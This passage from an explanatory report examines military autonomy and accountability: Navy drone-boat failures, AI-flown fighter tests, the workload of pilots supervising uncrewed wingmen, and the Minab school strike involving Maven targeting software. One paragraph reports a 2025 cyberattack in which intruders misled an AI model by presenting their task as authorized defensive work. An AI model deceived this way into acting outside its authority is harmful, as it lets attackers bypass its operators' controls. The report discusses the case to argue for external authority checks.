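The explanation is plausible, because one company may build a boat and its onboard controls while another writes the software that directs it. Suppose the outside program lists a boat as stopped, but the onboard controller still holds a throttle setting from an earlier command. The boat could then lurch forward even if each program is working as its maker designed. CSIS sees a related problem across the Pentagon's drones, because each manufacturer supplies control software that works only for its own machines.

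The people supervising the July test may have had little time to react. BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), can travel at 22 knots, or about 37 feet per second. If an operator takes ten seconds to notice a stalled boat and find the control for the one behind it, the second boat travels 370 feet at that speed. The boats' actual speed and the distance between them are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether anyone could have prevented the collision.

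In an earlier test, in May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, control software from Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Personnel spent the night towing them to shore and finished at 9 a.m. This account comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in part in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen.

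In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and complained of safety violations. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to the press coverage with a blog post that said, "We do fail … a lot." The sailors' report is the closest thing to an official record of what went wrong in these tests, but the public knows of it only through the Journal's reporting.

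### Officials, contracts and later boats

The Navy did publish a record of one dismissal. On May 27, 2025, it relieved Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office that buys its uncrewed vessels. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves PEO for Unmanned and Small Combatants* (2025) cites a loss of confidence after the Naval Inspector General substantiated a complaint, but does not describe the complaint. The support boat capsizing and the collision both happened after Smith left, so his removal was not a punishment for either.

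Reuters relied on unnamed sources for what happened afterward. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. No official has confirmed that the collision caused the pause, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The Navy's purchasing office was also under review because of a series of setbacks. In July, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had questioned whether some of the boats' capabilities were worth their cost. Reuters mentions no discipline for the people running the tests and no repayment by a supplier.

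The Navy kept using BlackSea's boats, for which it had committed at least $160 million. On July 17, 2026, a Navy uncrewed boat unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hulk of a retired assault ship, USS Peleliu, while a second GARC filmed. The armed boat worked as designed and left a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). According to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), operators can control GARCs one at a time or as a swarm. They can steer a boat by hand or give it a target to follow by radar.

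Saronic's boats reached combat first. Earlier that July, US Central Command sent three Corsairs, the company's larger design, against a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. The Maritime Executive, citing the U.S. Naval Institute, says the Navy did not control the boats. In June, a Saronic boat had rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The Navy has since moved to larger vessels, and in September it announced contracts with three firms for 30 of them at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*).

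These missions are good evidence that the boats can reach a target or a person in the water. They are less informative about the 2025 fault, which involved several boats close together and software from more than one supplier. For example, ramming an empty hulk with one boat does not test whether an operator can stop a boat when the one ahead of it stalls.

### An AI pilot with people aboard

The Air Force began working on AI control of fighters before it chose its wingman jets. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA and the Air Force then put such programs into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so its computers could make it fly like other aircraft.

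AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, one flew it in a dogfight against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. When DARPA announced the results in April 2024, it did not say who had won, but it said the safety pilots aboard had not needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

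The tests showed that a learning program could maneuver a real fighter at close range without breaking the safety rules for training flights. They did not show whether it could distinguish a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, since everyone knew who the opponent was. The X-62A also carried people who could feel the aircraft move and had little to do except watch one machine. In the wingman program, the uncrewed aircraft carry no one, and a single pilot directs several of them while flying a fighter.

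### How a wingman takes orders

Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter tells two uncrewed wingmen to search an area to the north. The pilot's command sets the task and the limits, such as a line the wingmen must not cross. Mission software then divides the area between the two jets and chooses their routes. Flight-control software flies those routes by moving the control surfaces and adjusting the engine. It also limits any turn that would overstress the aircraft.

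The Air Force set a common standard for connecting mission software to the aircraft, so that it could change one without rebuilding the other. The first jets were the YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, built by Anduril. For the prototypes, the Air Force paired the General Atomics jet with mission software from Collins Aerospace and the Anduril jet with software from Shield AI.

The pilot delegates steering, spacing and much of the searching to the jets, but still chooses their tasks. Air Force officials have said that a person will also decide when the jets use weapons. Whether the jets need the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 depends mainly on whether that person also selects each target.

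Separate software makes it easier to replace a bad supplier, but it also creates more connections to test. The anonymous account of the Navy's accidents attributes them to this kind of connection, between onboard systems and outside autonomy software. After a wingman accident, an investigator would need to know what the pilot ordered, what commands the mission software sent the jet, and what the flight controls did. These records may belong to three organizations.

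### The crash and the missile tests

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The Daily Upside reports that a mechanical problem damaged the YFQ-44A's engine in August, before a planned test flight.

At about 1 p.m. on April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) announced a pause in flights that day and said the company was looking for the cause. Defense One (2026) describes a joint investigation by the company and the Air Force. On May 21, the company reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, the point at which it balances, and that the jet was a total loss.

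An autopilot needs those figures because a jet's weight and center of gravity affect how it responds to its controls. A human operator could have done little so soon after takeoff unless the screen showed the wrong weight and someone recognized the error. The public accounts do not include what the operator saw or whether anyone tried to intervene.

David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said in an interview that the company had designed a new autopilot to handle a fighter's hard turns. The standard autopilot on its slower drones had flown close to 700,000 sorties, while the new one had flown about 43, according to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A fault that appears in one flight out of 20 has about an 11 percent chance of not appearing in 43 flights (0.95^43).

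"The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander said. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, agreed. He said the crash supported the decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. His argument is good here, because the loss was one uncrewed aircraft in a desert, and an exercise with Anduril's jet went ahead the same week. It would be weaker for a test near a crewed fighter, because the pilot would share the risk.

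Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that flights paused for six weeks. General Atomics corrected the software, but the Air Force has not released a full investigation report. None of the accounts mentions discipline or a financial penalty. On June 18, about ten weeks after the crash, the Air Force gave production contracts to both General Atomics and Anduril, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. General Atomics therefore kept its place in the program after losing an aircraft and six weeks of flying.

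The YFQ-44A then had a live-fire test in July, and the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in November, after flights with inert weapons to check the operator's commands, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the November shot was at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. A digital target exists only as data, so testers can check whether the jet can release and direct a missile without endangering another aircraft. It is a poor test of whether a pilot would recognize a friendly aircraft that the software had labeled hostile. An Air Force exercise called Emerald Flag was due in December.

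### Seconds for each decision

A pilot who must approve a wingman's shots also has to answer its other requests, such as whether to leave a search area or turn back with low fuel. The time available for each answer depends on the number of machines, how often each one needs a decision, and how much of the pilot's attention is free:

seconds per decision = (60 × share of attention) ÷ (machines × requests per machine per minute)

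The table uses invented request rates. Its last column assumes that flying the fighter takes 70 percent of the pilot's attention and leaves 30 percent for the wingmen.

| Machines | One request a minute each, full attention | Two requests a minute each, full attention | Two requests a minute each, 30% attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
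| 4 | 15 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 8 | 7.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

If an operator on the ground handles four machines and each sends one request a minute, the operator has 15 seconds per decision, the same time the sergeant at the air base had for her only decision. A pilot with two uncrewed wingmen can have much less. In 2023 the Air Force planned on roughly two wingmen for each crewed fighter, so the pilot's case is realistic, although the request rates are guesses.

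These averages are too generous, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose four machines each raise one request a minute at random moments, and an operator with no other duties needs nine seconds for each. The operator is busy 60 percent of the time. A standard formula from queuing theory gives the average wait before the operator even starts on a request:

average wait = (share of time busy × seconds per decision) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

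The average wait before the operator turns to a request is (0.6 × 9) ÷ (2 × 0.4), or about 7 seconds. If the operator takes 12 seconds per decision instead of 9, they are busy 80 percent of the time and the average wait rises to 24 seconds. Spending three more seconds on each decision thus adds about 17 seconds to the wait. Waits would probably be longer in combat, since two wingmen that detect the same missile will both need an answer at once.

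An impatient operator can shorten the queue by approving requests without reading them, and the records would still show a human decision for every shot. So investigators should compare the time an operator spent on each approval with the time needed to read what was on the screen.

### How many vehicles one person has managed

Robotics researchers use two measurements to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without help. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. If a boat can run alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person could in theory manage six boats, because the operator can attend to the five others during those 50 seconds. The estimate assumes that no two boats need help at once and that the operator loses no time remembering what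 each one was doing.

Experiments have found limits close to those this reasoning suggests. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 2007) describes a test in which 42 Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. With 16, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. The paper suggests that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. The missiles were highly autonomous and needed only occasional new orders, so the result does not mean that a fighter pilot could supervise 12 jets.

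A later field test involved many more robots. Julie Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who directed a mixed group of air and ground robots in a DARPA exercise at a military training site. The commander gave orders to groups of robots, not to each one, and completed the missions. However, the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, according to estimates based partly on body sensors. The exercise measured only one team's commander, so it cannot show how most soldiers would cope.

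The two results are compatible because they come from different jobs. In the Navy experiment, people made decisions about particular missiles and targets. In the swarm exercise, the commander chose tasks and left most decisions about individual robots to software. A person can direct a hundred machines if few of the machines' decisions need human input, but this doesn't show whether the decisions the person never sees are good.

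### Command by intent

Military commanders solved a version of this problem long before computers. A general cannot approve each platoon's movements, so many Western armies use mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and lets subordinates decide how to act. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating advanced machines in a similar way. They trace mission command to the Prussian army and describe it mainly through Australian doctrine.

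Hepworth and colleagues criticize "meaningful human control," a phrase used in the debate over autonomous weapons for the human involvement that responsible use requires. They think the phrase implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect the human role to move from control to command as machines improve. The commander would set out an operation's purpose, method and desired end, along with the risks that subordinates may take. A wingman aircraft would then request help only when it reached those limits.

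This approach would give the pilot more time for each request. Suppose four wingmen would each raise two requests a minute under close control, or eight in all. With 30 percent of her attention free, the pilot would have about 2.3 seconds for each. If clear orders let the software settle nine out of ten, she would face 0.8 requests a minute and have about 22 seconds for each.

But the software now makes 7.2 decisions a minute that the pilot does not check, or 216 over a half-hour fight. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 19 percent. Most errors might waste fuel, but one could send a missile toward a friendly aircraft. The case for command by intent therefore depends much more on which decisions the pilot hands over than on how many.

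*Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, gives another reason to focus on the commander's intent. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have moved forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few choices. They want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities that apply throughout the operation. They are right that approval at the end comes late, but their formulas for weighting a machine's behavior leave out the hard part, which is how to turn a commander's sentence into a reliable set of numbers.

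A lieutenant told to "protect the tanker" knows much that the order leaves out, such as that a friendly jet with a broken radio may fly toward the tanker because it needs fuel. He can also ask his captain what to do. Software has only the goals, limits and examples that people gave it. If nobody accounted for that jet, a program could attack it while following its instructions exactly. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this objection, rating several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines, depending on the context and the machine's role.

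People misread intent too. In 2003 a Patriot officer ordered launchers to ready without intending a shot, and a battery fired. But a new lieutenant has years of ordinary experience, and his commander can question him before a mission about what he has understood. Testing can do some of this for software, if the testers think of cases like the tanker and the broken radio. Having a language model explain the order back would not be enough, because a good explanation does not guarantee the right action in flight.

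An enemy may also try to change what the machine treats as its orders. In his commentary for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli cites a 2025 cyberattack in which intruders misled an AI model by presenting its task as authorized defensive work. He concludes that the final check on authority should sit outside the model, preferably in hardware the model does not control. A separate check of this kind is a better place for firm limits than Annett and Giordano's software. A wingman's mission software could determine how to protect the tanker, while a separate device blocked any missile launch without a valid command from the pilot.

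Oktenli proposes that a machine abort when authority is missing. Designers still need to choose a safe action for each situation, because doing nothing can also cause harm, as the Navy's idle boats show. A boat that loses its orders may need to leave a shipping lane before it stops, and a wingman aircraft has to keep flying.

Discipline is a harder obstacle to treating machines as subordinates. A lieutenant who ignores an order knows he can lose his rank or his freedom. Punishment cannot deter a program, and deleting it would satisfy few bereaved families. Software is easier to correct after a failure, because engineers can fix every copy, whereas a reprimand may change only one officer's behavior. The fix helps prevent another accident but does not hold anyone accountable for the first.

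Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine that gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability. They do not propose to move accountability to the machine, and a pilot who directs wingmen would keep all three. She should answer for an unclear order, or for sending the jets on a task outside their tested limits. If her order was sound and the software applied it badly, the officials who approved the software and the engineers who turned such orders into settings should face the harder questions.

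## Maven targeting software and the strike on the Minab school

A pilot directing uncrewed wingmen may have only seconds to answer each request. Staff officers who plan air strikes usually have longer, but software can now give them far more targets to check. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab in southern Iran. A military database still listed the site as part of a naval base. The officers who put the school on the target list were using the Maven Smart System, and people close to the case disagree about how much the software contributed to the mistake.

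### From a database record to a strike

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture for planners and commanders, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times based mainly on unnamed officials. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how planners can build a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program. Maven also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which can sort and summarize text.

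Suppose a planner wants to blind an enemy's coastal defenses, and an analyst recorded a radar station on a hill years ago. The software could show that record beside a recent photograph and an intercepted signal, and add the station to a list of recommended targets. The planner would then match the station with an available missile and send the proposal for review.

The military calls this sequence the kill chain. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists work out what a site is, and targeting staff assess how striking it would serve the operation. Lawyers review the proposal, a commander approves it, and a crew launches the weapon. Maven is used between the intelligence work and the reviews, so people can stop a bad target by correcting its record before it enters the program or by rejecting it afterward. But a reviewer who looks only at what Maven displays relies on the same record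 as the software, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 relied on their screens.

Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking it against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Semafor similarly reported that hours or days of work were reduced to minutes. These accounts come from officials and reporters, not tests, and faster preparation does not necessarily make a list more accurate.

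### The school and its old record

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on a Saturday, while children were there. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and says no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted that the US government had not confirmed any toll and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who distrusted the Iranian government's numbers.

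Reports also differ on the timing. Fox News describes two strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions specialist told Reuters that images and videos suggested the school and the neighboring base were hit simultaneously or nearly so. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, investigators should ask whether anyone saw the results of the first in time to stop the second.

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the compound together. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In December 2025 dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard. The school also had a website.

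According to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026), officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them. But the notes were in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so they did not reach the people building the target list.

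In the weeks before the war, analysts were rushing to update thousands of records. They began with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and left many fixed sites for later. This made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a fixed site can also change, for example when a barracks becomes a school. Central Command also considered the IRGC's navy a high priority, and the Minab site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. If both accounts are right, the site was treated as an urgent target even though rechecking it was a low priority.

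### The warnings that commanders set aside

CNN, citing three people familiar with the decisions, reported that the Pentagon's targeting system did warn that some of the records were old. According to a summary of that report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), alerts in the platform used to develop targets called for staff to verify the information again, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the list.

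If this is accurate, the Pentagon had already built in a human check for this kind of error, and the check failed because senior officers approved the targets anyway. That would be nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the software flagged the targets as doubtful and people overrode the warning.

The commanders may have had a reason to discount the alerts. Records for many of the opening targets were more than ten years old, so the same warning may have appeared on a great many of them, and it could not show whether a barracks had since become a school. F-35 commanders got used to overruling their maintenance software for a similar reason. That makes the mistake easier to understand but not much easier to excuse, because an old record on a target list can send a missile into the wrong building, while a false alarm about a wheel's logbook may create some paperwork for a squadron.

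Bloomberg's sources describe a different failure, in which some Central Command personnel expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain why the personnel expected this. Both accounts could be true. Senior officers may have seen the alerts in one program, while staff working later in another saw a target with no warning and assumed the software had checked it. The public reports do not establish whether the alerts appeared in Maven.

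### What is known about the AI's role

The best-supported fact is that the site was misclassified before it entered Maven, which several news organizations have reported from separate sources. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets and that it came out as a recommended target. That account makes Maven part of the process that led to the strike, but it does not show that an algorithm found the site or that people would have left it off a list prepared by hand.

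The same officials claim that over-reliance on AI helped cause the strike. This is a judgment about how people behaved, and the Pentagon has not published the evidence for it. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying intelligence deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and said that users of such tools often expect things their contracts do not cover.

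Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI. This conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than it seems to, because trusting a program to do a check it does not do is also a human error. Semafor points out that reviewers who had old information and no comparison of current and earlier photographs had little reason to doubt the target.

The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor describes a model that supplies pieces of data, which implies a smaller role. Neither report establishes that Claude was involved in the strike on the school. According to NDTV, the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations, although Trump had told agencies the day before the strike to stop using the company's products.

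Investigators could settle most of these questions with a few records:

- the history of the target's file, with who entered it, when, and from which database;
- the ranking Maven gave the site, and the data and software version behind that ranking;
- anything a language model wrote about the site, with the request that produced it;
- every warning attached to the file, who saw it, and who dismissed it;
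- the time each reviewer opened the file and approved it, and which images they looked at;
- the contract and training material that told users what Maven would check.

The algorithm hardly mattered if the site's rank came from a planner who typed in "IRGC navy, first day," but it contributed much more if it raised an obscure site above hundreds of others because the site matched the pattern of a naval base.

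### An investigation without a published report

Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that, within a week of the strike, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

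Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. They described a series of smaller decisions and missed chances rather than a single catastrophic choice. CNN had reported in July that the Pentagon had not yet launched the inquiry's final phase, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Bloomberg and CNN may have been describing different inquiries. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also draws on CNN, mentions both a delayed intelligence review and an independent investigation that had already interviewed service members.

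In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. It had apparently not released the report by late November, and it has not publicly accepted responsibility.

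Other official statements have been less careful. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "mistakes are made" in war, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. That description is hard to reconcile with satellite images, which show the school beside a base and behind its own fence, and being next to a base does not make a school a military target.

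Outside bodies have judged the strike more harshly. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake." In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence." It found reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. The internal report could strengthen or weaken these conclusions, especially if it establishes who read the warnings.

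Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the Pentagon's report on the strike. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. But under the House wording, the 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

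On November 10 the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution to impeach Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed it. One of its complaints was that he had cut staff from the offices that try to prevent civilian deaths, as WSVN's *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* reports. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so the Pentagon can expect further demands for the report.

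### The staff who looked for civilians

After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration set up teams to prevent and investigate such harm. Their program began in 2022 and called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack and analyze the risks to them, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. The table combines figures from Bloomberg, Straight Arrow News and an October letter by Democratic lawmakers that the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) published.

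| Staff working on civilian harm | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Pentagon | about 200 | fewer than 20 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | about 30 | 7 |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 |

Central Command later filled a few of the empty positions, Straight Arrow News reports, though the lawmakers' letter lists only one full-time employee there. Cooper has told Congress that the command is working to improve its protection of civilians. It held a symposium on the subject in Tampa in October, but any better procedures that result would still need staff to apply them to each target.

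No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. These officials know the work but may also have reasons to defend it, and their claim is about many strikes rather than Minab alone.

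The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have helped in this strike. There is a decent case that it would have, because the team's job included finding out who used the buildings around a target, and it could have found a fence, a playground and a school website. A reviewer would still have needed time to look and a commander willing to listen, and CNN's sources describe commanders who had already failed to heed one kind of warning.

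### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Less than two months after the strike, the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which the armed services choose what to attack. The doctrine had last been updated in September 2024. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a process lasting several years. It is unclear whether the revision reflects anything learned at Minab. The latest public version is from 2018, so outsiders know the new text only through Bloomberg's story.

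Its most disputed passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, which says AI will initiate actions while people monitor it. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

The same document warns the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight," and an appendix says automation cannot replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. It makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

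Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalize targets. An inquiry that examines only the officer who approved the Minab school as a target would therefore miss the people who decided how many targets the staff had to finish, and by when.

"Initiates actions" could describe a program that orders a new satellite photograph whenever a record is more than five years old. Such a program might have saved the school. The phrase could also describe a program that assigns a missile to a building and proceeds unless the officer on the loop objects. A useful rule would let software act alone to gather information but not to commit a weapon.

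The Pentagon has promised a human in the loop for critical decisions, and it told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets." In June, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision." The statement to Bloomberg is consistent with what officials have said about Minab, as long as recommending a target does not count as selecting it. People approved that strike, and by most accounts several of them had the chance to reject it.

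### How long a reviewer has

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure alone does not show that anyone rushed, because many people can review targets at once and much of the work took place before the war. The time available at any one stage of review is:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ number of targets

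The number of reviewers at Central Command is not public. The table assumes 1,000 targets, 12-hour shifts with no breaks, and one reviewer for each target at that stage.

| Reviewers | One day of work | One week of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 42 | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a target properly, which might involve finding a recent satellite image, comparing it with an older one, looking up the address on a public map and recording the result. Checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours. Working 12-hour shifts, ten people, as many as Central Command's civilian-harm team had before the cuts, would finish in just over four days, while one person would need about 42.

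The half hour is a guess, and those ten people had other duties. Still, the result suggests that a small staff, though not a single person, could have checked every target on the first day's list with a week's notice. Reviewing a database of several thousand records would take correspondingly longer, which is a good reason to begin with the sites that commanders mean to hit first.

Faster software makes the problem worse if the number of reviewers stays the same. If a program proposes one target a minute and ten reviewers each need 30 minutes per target, they clear 20 an hour while 60 arrive, leaving 480 waiting after a 12-hour shift. The commander can then strike fewer targets, find more reviewers or accept shorter checks, and in the opening hours of a war the pressure is toward shorter checks.

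To make a real decision, a reviewer needs enough time, independent information, and the ability to refuse without having to explain the delay to an angry superior. The rejection rate is a poor test of this, since a very low rate could mean either excellent recommendations or careless reviewers. Commanders could learn more by slipping a few known wrong targets into an exercise, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approve most of them, even several reviewers' signatures give little assurance that a target is valid.

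### Software that finds mistakes

Some targeting experts want more AI in the process. They told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The new doctrine makes a similar point about confirming information by comparing data from several sensors. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, though their number and seriousness are unknown.

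The Minab case supports this argument. The information needed to catch the error already existed in an analyst's log, commercial satellite images and the school's website, but people failed to bring it together in time. Computers are good at searching several sources for the same address, which is dull work that a human reviewer on the 300th target of a shift will do badly.

It is hard to design warnings that commanders will act on. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 targets carry an alert that the record is old, and that five of those 700 have become schools or clinics. Only one alert in 140 points to a real problem, and a commander in a hurry will probably approve all the targets without checking them. If a map search instead flags 50 targets, including four of the five, about one flag in 12 is correct. At half an hour per target, two reviewers could check all 50 in about twelve and a half hours.

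A flag that names the school is also harder to dismiss than one that gives the age of a file. An officer who overrides it has to decide that the map is wrong, and leaves a record of that decision. But the fifth site in this example has no flag, and reviewers may give it less attention than before because the software seems to have cleared it. Some Central Command personnel had already assumed that Maven cleared sites, when it apparently had no such function.

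Commanders also choose whether to use the time that software saves to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. If better software halved the share of mistaken targets but commanders tripled the number of strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by 50%.

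## Who can be disciplined, prosecuted or sued

After a strike like the one on Minab, the families of the dead may want punishment, compensation or both. American law deals with these separately. Commanders and military prosecutors decide on punishment. Compensation can come from a lawsuit, a benefit program or a voluntary payment, but Congress and the courts have barred many of the lawsuits. The government can therefore admit a fatal mistake even when no court convicts anyone and the families have nobody they can sue.

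### What commanders and prosecutors must show

Administrative discipline requires the least proof. A superior who loses confidence in an officer can reprimand the officer or remove them from command without accusing them of a crime. A reprimand may end a career, because promotion boards can read it. For minor offenses, a commander can also cut a person's pay or rank without a trial. A court-martial is a criminal trial in which prosecutors must prove every part of an offense beyond a reasonable doubt. The table lists the main possibilities under US military law and the law of war.

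| Measure or charge | What someone must show |
|---|---|
| Reprimand or removal from command | Poor judgment or a superior's loss of confidence |
| Dereliction of duty | The person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed in it willfully or through neglect |
| Negligent homicide | A lack of ordinary care caused a death, and the conduct harmed discipline or discredited the service |
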